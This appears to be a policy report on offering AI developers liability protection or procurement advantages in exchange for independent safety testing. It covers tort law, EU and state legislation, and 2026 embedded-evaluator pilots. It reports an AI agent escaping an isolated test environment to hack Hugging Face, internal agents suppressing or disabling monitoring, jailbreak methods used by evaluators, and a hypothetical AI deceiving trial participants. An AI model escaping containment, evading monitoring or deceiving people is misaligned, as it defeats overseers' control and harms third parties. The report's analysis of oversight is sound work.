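# Liability protection and government purchasing as incentives for AI developers to accept outside safety testing

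## Outside testing, liability and public purchasing: the basic ideas

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) test their own systems, and outsiders depend heavily on what those companies choose to publish about the results. A government that wants an independent check can require one by law or reward developers that accept one. Two such rewards are protection in court, which leaves a tested developer with less legal risk if its system harms someone, and favourable treatment when public bodies buy AI. Both have precedents in older industries such as medicines, aviation and cybersecurity.

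External evaluation is the testing or auditing of an AI system, or of its developer's safety practices, by a body that the developer does not control.

### What outside evaluators do

Some evaluators look for dangerous capabilities. To test whether a model could help someone break into computer networks, they build a practice network with known weaknesses, give the model the usual hacking tools, run it many times and record how far it gets. For biology, they may set problems that trained scientists find hard, or compare beginners who have the model's help with beginners who do not. Evaluators have to give the model good instructions and repeated attempts, because a less thorough test understates what a determined user could get out of it. They often ask for a version that does not refuse requests, since a refusal can hide a capability. These tests estimate what the system can do, not how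 likely anyone is to use it that way.

Testing the safeguards is a separate job. Safeguards include the model's training to refuse harmful requests, the filters that screen its answers, and the monitoring of accounts. Evaluators act as attackers by rewording forbidden requests, disguising them or splitting them into harmless-looking pieces. They record how many hours it takes to find a method that works and whether it works on many requests or only one. If they find none, that is weak evidence that the safeguards are secure, because another attacker may have more time.

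An audit may check whether a company followed its own safety framework, without any contact with the model. Several leading developers have published these frameworks, which describe the capabilities that would worry the company and the precautions it will take if a model acquires them. An auditor compares the framework with the company's records and interviews its staff to find out, for example, whether the company ran the promised tests before release and whether the person with authority to stop the release saw the results. A company with a poor framework can pass such an audit if it followed the framework.

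Government institutes, non-profit organisations and commercial firms all do this work. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, tests leading companies' models for dangerous capabilities and probes their safeguards. METR, an American non-profit, measures how long and difficult a task AI systems can complete on their own. Schellman, a commercial audit firm, certified the management system of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Such a certificate covers a company's procedures and does not measure what its models can do. None of these bodies can compel a developer to open its models or files, so there is interest in giving developers a reason to agree.

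### What a developer already risks in court

A developer can owe damages without breaking any AI statute. In the United States, most such claims arise under tort law, the mostly state-made law that lets injured people sue those who wronged them. According to a legal analysis in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) already owe a general duty of reasonable care to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. A company that carelessly develops, stores or releases a model may have to pay for the resulting physical harm or property damage.

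The usual claim is negligence. In California the plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that damages followed. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach and was foreseeable enough for the law to count it. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) gives the example of an imaginary company that sells navigation software for self-driving vehicles. To save money, the company skips recommended safety protocols and releases the software without adequate tests in construction zones. A vehicle then meets an unmarked road closure, accelerates and severely injures a pedestrian. The missing tests are the breach, because a reasonable software company would have run them. If the vehicle's manufacturer also contributed by leaving out a manual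 override, the pedestrian recovers proportionately less from the software company.

A developer can already lose a negligence case because it did not test, and a thorough testing programme helps it show that it took care. But negligence law gives no fixed weight to outside testing, and a developer cannot know beforehand how much weight a jury will give it.

Negligence law also handles some AI harms poorly. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that courts should widen the duty of care to cover economic and emotional injury when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. Ramakrishnan would also borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability, so that plaintiffs could use the malfunction itself as evidence without finding the exact error behind it. If courts adopted these proposals, developers would stand to lose more.

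Product liability is the other main route. *Insuring emerging risks* (Institute for Law & AI, 2024) defines it as strict liability for commercial sellers, so an injured person need not prove carelessness. The plaintiff must still show a defect, and in design cases many courts ask whether a safer reasonable design was available, so the parties still argue about many of the same questions of care.

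American law has not settled whether a chatbot is a product. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) covers twelve cases against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, that a San Francisco court coordinated in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate safety testing. OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software based service". In a separate case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the court treated a chatbot as a product because the allegations concerned specific design features. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI also asked a Florida federal judge to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing in part that ChatGPT is not a product. After the plaintiffs amended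 their claims, OpenAI again moved to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

Litigation over social media gives some encouragement to plaintiffs suing AI developers. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* recounts that a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor. In June 2026 the judge let the verdict stand, citing substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had done harm regardless of its content. Meta expects to win on appeal, and a chatbot differs from a feed of other people's posts, so the case only suggests how courts might treat AI developers. Public authorities are also suing. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI in their own states'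 courts on 14 October 2026, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks.

### Why passing a test does not settle the case

In American law, meeting an official safety standard generally does not settle whether a developer is liable, and compliance counts for much less than a violation. Under section 14 of the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a person who violates a safety statute without excuse is negligent if the statute aims to prevent that type of accident and protect that class of victim. Under the traditional rule for product cases, as Wittlin describes it in *Evidence of Compliance*, a court will generally admit evidence that a product met a safety regulation, and the jury may find it persuasive, but that evidence does not decide whether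 the design was defective. Courts have long treated such regulations as a minimum.

In a New Mexico case, for example, Virginia Brooks sued Beech Aircraft after her husband died in a 1988 crash, claiming that the plane, built in 1968, should have had shoulder harnesses. The state's Supreme Court held that she could prove a design defect without showing that the manufacturer had violated any regulation, code or standard that applied to the plane.

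Pennsylvania gives compliance even less weight. In December 2023, Justice Mundy (2023) announced the state Supreme Court's judgment that evidence of compliance with industry and government standards remains inadmissible in strict product liability cases. Wittlin counts Pennsylvania among a small minority of states that exclude such evidence.

Geistfeld (2023) finds that the same principle underlies the doctrines on violating a statute or regulation, complying with one, and federal displacement of state claims: courts defer to a statute or regulation when the policy decision behind it bears on the question in the lawsuit. If that is right, courts have little reason to defer to a voluntary AI evaluation, because no legislature or agency has decided that a model which passes is safe enough. A statute that rewards evaluation would give courts such a decision to defer to.

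### California's AB 316

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". AB 316, signed in October 2025, added the section, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Without it, a developer might have claimed that the system's own decision was an independent cause that broke the chain of causation between the company's conduct and the injury. Legislative staff acknowledged that no court had tested this argument.

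TechNet, a network of technology executives, objected that the bill risked strict liability for any harm associated with AI, because it would remove arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. The final text largely meets this objection. Defendants keep every other affirmative defence, may bring evidence on causation and foreseeability, and may point to the fault of others. DLA Piper's *California delivers a new batch of AI-related legislation* (2025) describes it as unclear how courts would interpret the bar on pleading autonomy. The hard case will be a developer who says that nobody could have foreseen what the model did, which resembles a plea of autonomy but is also an argument about foreseeability. A record of serious outside testing is one of the few things that could support that argument.

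### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product, a question American courts are still arguing over. Manufacturers of defective products must compensate injured people regardless of fault. The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date that a May 2026 correction moved by one day. The preamble to the text awaiting signature, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), counts AI providers as manufacturers even when customers use the system through the cloud. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Free and open-source software outside commercial activity is exempt. The directive covers death, injury (including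 medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. Purely financial loss and discrimination are not enough on their own for a claim.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Courts must, however, presume a defect if any of these holds:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that the claimant was entitled to see;
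- the claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

Another presumption matters more for AI. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. Under the preamble, a claimant in an AI case need not explain the system's specific characteristics or how these make the causal link harder to establish. The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions.

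None of these presumptions favours the developer. A product that breaks a mandatory rule is presumed defective, but meeting every rule creates no presumption of safety. Compliance excuses a manufacturer only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. A manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This standard is objective, so the defence would fail if an outside evaluator had found the problem, whatever the developer knew.

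The directive also prevents member states from rewarding testing with a cap on these claims or an exemption from them. Member states may not set a different level of protection except where the directive permits it, and Article 15 rules out national laws that limit or exclude the manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

National versions still differ in some details. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) counted three countries that had finished implementation with less than four months left: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. They noted that the Finnish and Swedish proposals drop the word "excessive" from the difficulties a claimant must face, which is arguably an easier test. Germany published its act in October, and A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) describes a late change that lets courts order third parties, including suppliers and software or service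 providers, to disclose evidence. Courts could presumably order an outside evaluator to disclose its test results too, subject to protections for trade secrets.

### Forms of protection in court

A legislature that wants to reward evaluation changes these default rules. Lawyers use "safe harbour" for any rule that protects a company from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. The protection inside can be slight or nearly total. Suppose that a developer has passed the required evaluation, its model then harms someone, and the victim sues for $50 million:

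| Protection | What it means | What happens in the $50 million case |
|---|---|---|
| Evidentiary relevance rule | The court may weigh the evaluation, which does not decide the case | The jury hears about the evaluation and may still award the full sum |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court starts from a conclusion, such as that the developer took reasonable care, until the other side brings enough evidence to overturn it | The victim needs strong contrary evidence, for instance that staff ignored a known fault |
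| Affirmative defence | The developer must prove a ground that defeats or reduces the claim even if the victim's facts are true | If the developer proves that it met the conditions, it pays less or nothing |
| Liability cap | The law fixes an upper limit on damages | With a cap of $10 million, the victim bears the other $40 million |
| Immunity | The victim cannot recover on the claims covered | The dispute shrinks to whether the immunity applies |

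The ranking from weak to strong is rough. A plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness, so a presumption of reasonable care adds little unless the statute demands unusually strong evidence to overturn it. An affirmative defence can end a case, but the developer has to prove it. A cap helps only when damages would exceed it, so it matters most for catastrophic claims. An immunity with an exception for carelessness gives little protection against negligence suits.

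A public agency might certify that the conditions are met, or an independent verification organization (IVO) might do so. An IVO is a private body that a state licenses or designates to assess AI systems and their risks, as in California's SB 813. Under pre-emption, federal law displaces state law, including state lawsuits. If Congress provides no federal claim in their place, the effect on the victim is close to immunity for the developer.

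Each of these protections is worth only as much as the liability it removes, and that liability could grow. Grande (2026) reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* that a Democrat in the House of Representatives released draft legislation on 7 October 2026 to make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers.

### Advantages in public purchasing

When a government buys AI, it can ask suppliers for things that it has not required of the whole industry. A procurement preference gives suppliers that meet a standard an advantage in the tender, such as extra points or priority. A procurement condition is a requirement for selling to the government at all.

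Suppose one supplier in a tender scores 80 points on price and quality and its rival scores 76. If the buyer adds five points for a completed external evaluation and only the rival has one, the rival wins by 81 to 80. If the first supplier had scored 82, it would have won without an evaluation. If the buyer instead made the evaluation a condition, the first supplier would be excluded whatever its score. The effect of a preference therefore depends largely on how many points it carries, and with enough points it works like a condition. Buyers can also write testing into the contract, so that the duty continues after the sale and covers later versions of the system.

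Government purchasing does not affect the rights of injured people, which is an advantage over liability protection, but its reach is narrower. A developer that does not care about government customers can ignore it, and a buyer who asks only about the product on offer learns nothing about the developer's other models.

### Why reward testing instead of ordering it

Requiring tests is more direct than rewarding them, and some laws do make audits compulsory. But a mandate needs a legislature willing to pass it, an agency with the staff to enforce it, and a text that specifies what evaluators must test while the methods are still changing. Evaluators also depend on cooperation. A company that wants the result has reason to hand over internal records and an unguarded version of its model, while a company under orders may supply the minimum. Industry resists incentives less than mandates, and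 a public buyer can often set terms for its own contracts without a new statute. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises a panel whose participants listed safe harbours, sector rules and the courts as tools to use together. Incentives also have drawbacks. Taxpayers lose if the government buys a more expensive or weaker product, victims lose if they recover less, and a developer with less to lose may take less care, a problem economists call moral hazard. These drawbacks are hard to justify unless the reward has additionality, meaning that it brings about testing that would not otherwise have happened, and the developers readiest to claim a reward may well be those that would have let the testers in anyway.

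## When a developer gains from being tested

Whether a reward leads to extra testing depends on what the developer could gain and lose. A simple model of this choice shows how large the reward must be and who pays for it. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any real company.

### The developer's sum

Let q be the chance, in a given year, that the developer's system causes a harm that leads to a lawsuit, and let L be what the developer loses if that happens. L includes damages or a settlement, lawyers' fees and revenue from customers who leave. Without testing, the expected loss is qL a year.

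Testing lowers this loss in two ways. Evaluators find faults and the developer fixes them, so a share e of the harms never happens. The law then removes a share s of the loss from the harms that still occur, which leaves an expected loss of (1−s)(1−e)qL. The developer may also gain G from government sales. Against these gains stand the evaluators' fees and the staff time they take up (C), the delay to the release (D) and the damage that test records could do in a later lawsuit (K). The developer submits to testing if

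qL − (1−s)(1−e)qL + G > C + D + K

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Yearly chance of a harm that leads to a suit | 2% |
| L | Developer's loss if it happens | $500 million |
| s | Share of the loss that the protection removes | 0.3 |
| e | Share of harms that testing prevents | 0.1 |
| C + D + K | Fees, delay and damaging records | $2m + $3m + $1m = $6m |

The developer's expected loss is $10 million a year without testing and 0.7 × 0.9 × $10 million = $6.3 million with it. Testing therefore saves the developer $3.7 million but costs it $6 million, so it will refuse testing unless government sales bring in more than the $2.3 million difference.

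The statute accounts for $2.7 million of the $3.7 million. The developer would save the other $1 million even without legal protection, because it fixes faults. So if there are no government sales to win, the protection changes the decision only when testing costs between $1 million and $3.7 million. The developer would test anyway if testing cost less, and refuse anyway if it cost more.

The answer depends heavily on the size of the expected loss. If L were $2 billion, testing would gain the developer $14.8 million, and it would submit without any government sales. A legislature could also offer more protection. With L at $500 million, protection alone is enough once s exceeds about 0.56. But L includes the loss of customers, which a statute can't reverse, so a law that halves damages removes less than half of L.

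The calculation also leaves out developers' dislike of uncertainty. A company that fears one ruinous verdict may pay well over $3.7 million to remove that risk. According to an essay in The Dispatch, the incentive depends on developers' worry that courts could apply liability in ways nobody foresaw. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a paper from Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification organizations, likewise presents tort protection as a source of "legal certainty". If developers want that certainty, the protection will lose value as courts settle the law on chatbots, even if average damages stay the same.

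### When protection makes the public less safe

Suppose the protected developer spends less on its other precautions, and this moral hazard raises the chance of harm by a fraction m. The yearly chance is then q(1−e)(1+m), which is below q only if m is below e/(1−e). With e at 0.1, that limit is about 11%. If m is 5%, the chance of harm falls from 2% to 1.89%. If m is 20%, it rises to 2.16%.

That limit assumes that the protection caused the testing. If the developer would have tested anyway, its risk would already have been 1.8%, so any moral hazard leaves the public worse off. The limit also reflects only how often harm happens, but the protection reduces what victims recover too. If L consists entirely of payments to victims, the protection in the example shifts $2.7 million a year in expected losses from the developer to the people its system injures.

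The value of e depends on what the evaluators look at. In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for covert disobedience, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a test of the finished model could not have caught this incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells external testing and would gain from more of it, but its point about timing is hard to dispute. For harms inside the company, a certificate based on a test just before release has an e close to zero, so even slight moral hazard would outweigh it. The nearest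 evidence on the likely size of m comes from industries that already limit liability.

### Harms too large to pay for

So far L has been money that the developer would pay, but after a catastrophe it could not pay in full. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes how liability affects one. A person with $30,000 who faces liability of $100,000 treats it like liability of $30,000, because that is all he can lose. The same is true of companies. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility itself can lose at most $100 million.

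Suppose an AI developer could pay $20 billion before it failed, and a catastrophe does $1 trillion of damage. A law that removed 30% of the developer's liability would still leave it owing $700 billion, so it would lose its $20 billion anyway and gain nothing from the protection. A cap of $10 billion would save it $10 billion, but if the yearly chance of the catastrophe is one in 10,000, that saving is worth $1 million a year, less than the $6 million that testing costs.

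A legislature therefore cannot induce much testing by offering protection from liability for catastrophes, although catastrophic risks are what many outside evaluators look for. Such protection also creates little moral hazard, because the threat of a judgment the developer could never pay was doing little to restrain it. Protection is most valuable to the developer for medium-sized harms, which it can afford to pay for. Liability also deters those harms best, so protection attracts the developer to testing largely by removing the financial risk that kept it careful.

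Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a $2,000 precaution cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 5%. It is worth taking because it prevents $5,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, a person with $30,000 saves only 5% of $30,000, or $1,500, and skips it. Under negligence, the precaution ends his liability altogether, which saves him 10% of $30,000, or $3,000, so he takes it. Likewise, a safe harbour that removes all liability after a successful evaluation can motivate a company that couldn't pay full damages to meet the evaluators' requirements, but it gives the company no legal reason to do more.

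Being judgment-proof also weakens the motive to insure. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses he would never have borne himself. Some governments make insurance compulsory for this reason. Shavell showed in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful the policyholder is, and weakens the incentive to take care when they cannot. Outside testing is one way for an insurer to observe how careful an AI developer is.

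### Test records as evidence

K is the hardest of the costs to estimate, because it depends on what the evaluators find. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, in a stage called discovery. If an evaluator's report describes a fault, the plaintiff can use it to show that the developer could have foreseen the harm. If the developer released the system without fixing the fault, the report also helps to prove breach of duty. The report may raise the damages too, because punitive damages traditionally require malice or recklessness (Weil 2024, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*), and a written warning that managers ignored is good evidence of recklessness.

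In California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, Attorney General Rob Bonta used the company's own disclosures against it, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI had reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, and it later published research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Discovery could also reach findings that OpenAI did not publish.

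Avoiding tests does not protect a developer from liability, since failing to test can itself be the breach. K is therefore the difference between the developer's legal exposure if it tests and its exposure if it does not, and it varies from case to case. Finding and fixing a fault may even help the defence. The most damaging fault is one that the developer found but could not fix, or could fix only by postponing a profitable release.

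Legislators could remove K with a privilege, a rule that keeps certain records out of court. In the example this would save the developer $1 million and narrow the gap from $2.3 million to $1.3 million, so it would not be enough by itself. It might do more to improve the tests, since staff can speak openly to an evaluator whose notes will never reach a jury. But it would also make it harder for injured people to prove their claims, because they have no access to the model's training or the company's monitoring, and the evaluator's report may be the only independent account of what the developer knew. A narrower privilege could protect the report but not the underlying facts, so a plaintiff could still question engineers under oath about the fault. This would weaken the plaintiff's case less than a full privilege, but the developer would also gain less from it.

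### Which developers volunteer first

Developers know more about their own systems than the public does, and those that expect good results have the most reason to volunteer for testing. If s is raised to 0.6 in the example and fees and delay still cost $5 million, a careful developer volunteers and a careless one does not. The careful developer has few faults left to find, so e is only 0.02, and little in its records would embarrass it, so K is $0.2 million. It gains $6.08 million from testing and pays $5.2 million. The careless developer has many faults, so e is 0.3, but its records would be dangerous in court, so K is $4 million. It would gain $7.2 million from testing but pay $9 million.

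The public needed the second developer to accept testing, which would have prevented 30% of its harms, compared with 2% of the first developer's. The first developer still receives the liability protection, and the room for moral hazard at that company is only about 2%.

Fathom sees an advantage in the same mechanism, because certificates would give careful companies an edge over competitors and help the most trustworthy products rise. A respectable economic argument supports this. Once the best companies hold certificates, customers start to wonder about the others, which gives the next-best company a reason to get one, and so on down the market. But this works only if customers notice a missing certificate and care about it, and many of the people a dangerous model could hurt are not customers of any AI company. Weil (2026) makes this point in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*,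 noting that product certification works partly because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn.

### The case for leaving liability whole

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is a leading critic of trading liability protection for testing. He starts from the view that AI developers create risks that other people bear, and that the standard remedy is to make developers pay. A developer that expects to pay for harm looks for the cheapest way to prevent it, whether that is testing, tighter security or a slower release. In his 2026 essay, he argues that a liability shield replaces this broad incentive with a narrow one to do whatever earns the shield. He adds that because developers would choose and pay their verifiers, they would look for lenient ones.

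The obvious weakness of liability is the judgment-proof problem, in which a developer cannot pay for all the harm it causes. Weil concedes in the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could be compensated. He proposes collecting earlier, through punitive damages in cases that could easily have gone much worse. In his 2024 article he imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and secretly deceives and coerces people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, $10 million in all. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages, so the developer would pay the full $2 billion.

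Weil acknowledges that the extra award is 200 times the compensation and that courts have been reluctant to approve high multiples. Jurors would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, but he replies that every other way of managing AI risk needs such an estimate, usually earlier and with less information. He accepts that the method fails if small warning accidents are rare, or if the precautions that prevent small accidents do little against large ones.

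Instead of a shield, Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that misjudges the risk loses money, so it has reason to hire good evaluators and listen to them. Yearly policies would cover the whole company, and a major new training run or the release of a model's full code and parameters would trigger a reassessment. Weil does not claim that premiums would reflect the worst cases, since no private insurer could cover a loss like the estimated $16 trillion that COVID-19 cost the United States. For those risks he wants targeted public oversight and disclosure of insurers' assessments. The scheme also depends on developers remaining liable. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned that insurance probably will not work without liability, and a developer with a broad shield has little left to insure.

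Others doubt that lawsuits can do so much. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, whose article prompted Weil's in 2024, see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. They worry that courts will adapt too slowly, that strict liability will hinder innovation and that some developers will go ahead whatever the legal risk. Weil answers that a legislature can write the liability rules in advance and that a cautious insurer can restrain a less careful company. According to Weil's *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and put small developers at a disadvantage.

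Another reply is that liability gives a developer reason to look for faults but no reason to show anyone what it found. Regulators, customers and rival developers could all use the results of an outside evaluation, but the developer does not count their benefit when deciding whether to be tested. This is a good argument for rewarding evaluation, but a weaker one for funding the reward out of victims' damages. In the example, testing without legal protection gains the developer $1 million and costs it $6 million, leaving a $5 million shortfall. Under the protection, government sales cover $2.3 million of this, and injured people cover the other $2.7 million by recovering less. The government could instead pay the full $5 million directly, which would create no moral hazard. The protection's advantage is political, since it needs no line in a budget and developers will lobby for it.

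### What AI companies face in 2026

Legal exposure is growing, though unevenly. OpenAI already faced private suits over ChatGPT and suits that eight states filed in October. It now also faces one that California Attorney General Bonta filed in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he alleges a public nuisance and breaches of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and describes the attack as one of 80 known incidents. He wants a court to order changes to how the company works and to take back profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and points to the technical and independent reports it has published since July.

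A shield against tort claims by injured people might not cover much of this, because the attorney general is asking for a court order and the surrender of profits on behalf of the state. For a developer in OpenAI's position, s is smaller than the wording of a tort shield suggests unless the legislature also restrains its own attorney general, which is a lot to ask.

Developers may face more claims. *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (Ryan, Vance and Boley, 2026) surveyed bills that state legislators had introduced but not passed by January. A Michigan bill would let minors and their guardians sue over chatbots capable of encouraging self-harm, with punitive damages available. A Florida bill would allow suits for up to $10,000 per violation. By contrast, a federal executive order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and sought a national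 framework to displace them. Developers that expect Congress to remove their liability without asking for anything in return have no reason to accept testing in exchange for partial protection.

Insurers are still working out how to respond. Ryan and colleagues, who are lawyers writing for the industry, advise underwriters to consider adding AI-specific terms to their policies. These terms can narrow or extend cover. A developer whose insurer excludes AI claims bears more of L itself, which makes legal protection more attractive. According to Weil, Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies for losses from chatbot errors. He expects the market not to offer cover for the largest catastrophes unprompted because, as in Shavell's argument, developers will not pay to insure losses they could never be made to bear.

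### Testing that developers already accept

Leading developers let outsiders test their models before any legislature offered them liability protection in return. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI institute also tests models on a voluntary basis. Neither arrangement reduces a developer's legal liability.

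In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same. On 29 September six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company monitors its own models, has an internal team check the controls, works with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and has an independent board committee oversee the whole process. The government appoints no common auditor and prescribes no testing method. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists self-policing among its basic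 terms.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR has begun work with employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments, and that it is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture is a paid evaluator that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

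OpenAI followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they receive some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and partly trained models, depending on what each evaluation requires. The engagements are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests.

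Outsiders thought this fell short of what Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Legal caution could explain some of these limits, since a plaintiff would want to find internal messages in an evaluator's files, but OpenAI has not given that reason.

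OpenAI did this without a reward, which is the important fact for additionality. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises the result but points out that nobody was forcing the company to do anything. ITPro describes the announcement as a response to political pressure, while OpenAI links the work to its commitments under the accord, and both can be right. Eight states had also already sued OpenAI when it signed up its assessors, and fear of liability, which a shield would relieve, may be one reason it let them in.

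If a statute gave the $2.7 million protection to a company that already has METR at work in its offices, it would reduce what victims recover without adding any testing. It would be better to offer the protection in return for something developers have so far withheld, such as access to staff without the company's approval, assessments that continue from one model to the next, or the evaluator's right to publish without the company's consent. The statute could also limit the protection to developers that have not signed any agreement, though these may have the worst records to hide and so the highest K.

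Voluntary testing may not last, however. Companies can stop volunteering, and nothing in the accord lets a court enforce it. Apollo Research, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), warned that the pledges may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the companies' decisions. Mowshowitz already sees the November programme as a retreat from Altman's promise in September. If public attention fades and the pilots lapse after a few months, a reward that looked wasteful in late 2026 might sustain tests that would otherwise have stopped.

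## Court protection for AI systems that pass independent verification

While OpenAI and Anthropic were letting in evaluators they chose themselves, several state legislatures were working on laws that would reward outside safety checks in court. Under these bills, private bodies approved by the state check AI systems for safety, and a developer whose system passes has an advantage if someone later sues over it. That advantage would defeat many claims under Ohio's bill but makes little difference under California's law.

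### Where the idea came from

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed an early version called regulatory markets. Legislators know which harms they want to prevent but seldom have the technical knowledge to write the rules, and an industry that regulates itself is accountable to no one. Hadfield and Clark would have the government set the required outcomes and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best ways of achieving them. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators.

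Companies need a reward for buying verification only if it is voluntary. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, proposed that private bodies under government oversight certify frontier developers that choose to take part, and that those developers be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models.

Fathom has backed the voluntary version in state legislatures. It sponsored California's bill, and when Connecticut's legislature passed a pilot, Fathom published a statement in which Hadfield praised it as a "working framework". She described a system in which the government sets the safety outcomes, licensed experts check whether companies meet them, and companies opt in for the benefits. This version drops the requirement that companies buy the experts' services, so participation depends on how attractive the benefits are.

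### Ohio's presumption against liability

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, which Representative Mathews introduced in the 2025–2026 session, would give defendants more protection than California's law does. The attorney general would license verifiers, and each licence would specify the risks, and sometimes the market segment, that the verifier may assess. Verification would be voluntary for developers. The bill was still pending in mid-2026, when TechNet, a network of technology executives, called it a proposal in a letter quoted in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

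The protection applies to lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The system must hold a licensed verifier's verification at the time of the injury. The injury must arise from a risk that the verifier was licensed to assess and did assess, and the system must fall within any market segment named in the licence. So a certificate covering only cyberattacks would not protect a developer whose chatbot gave lethal medical advice.

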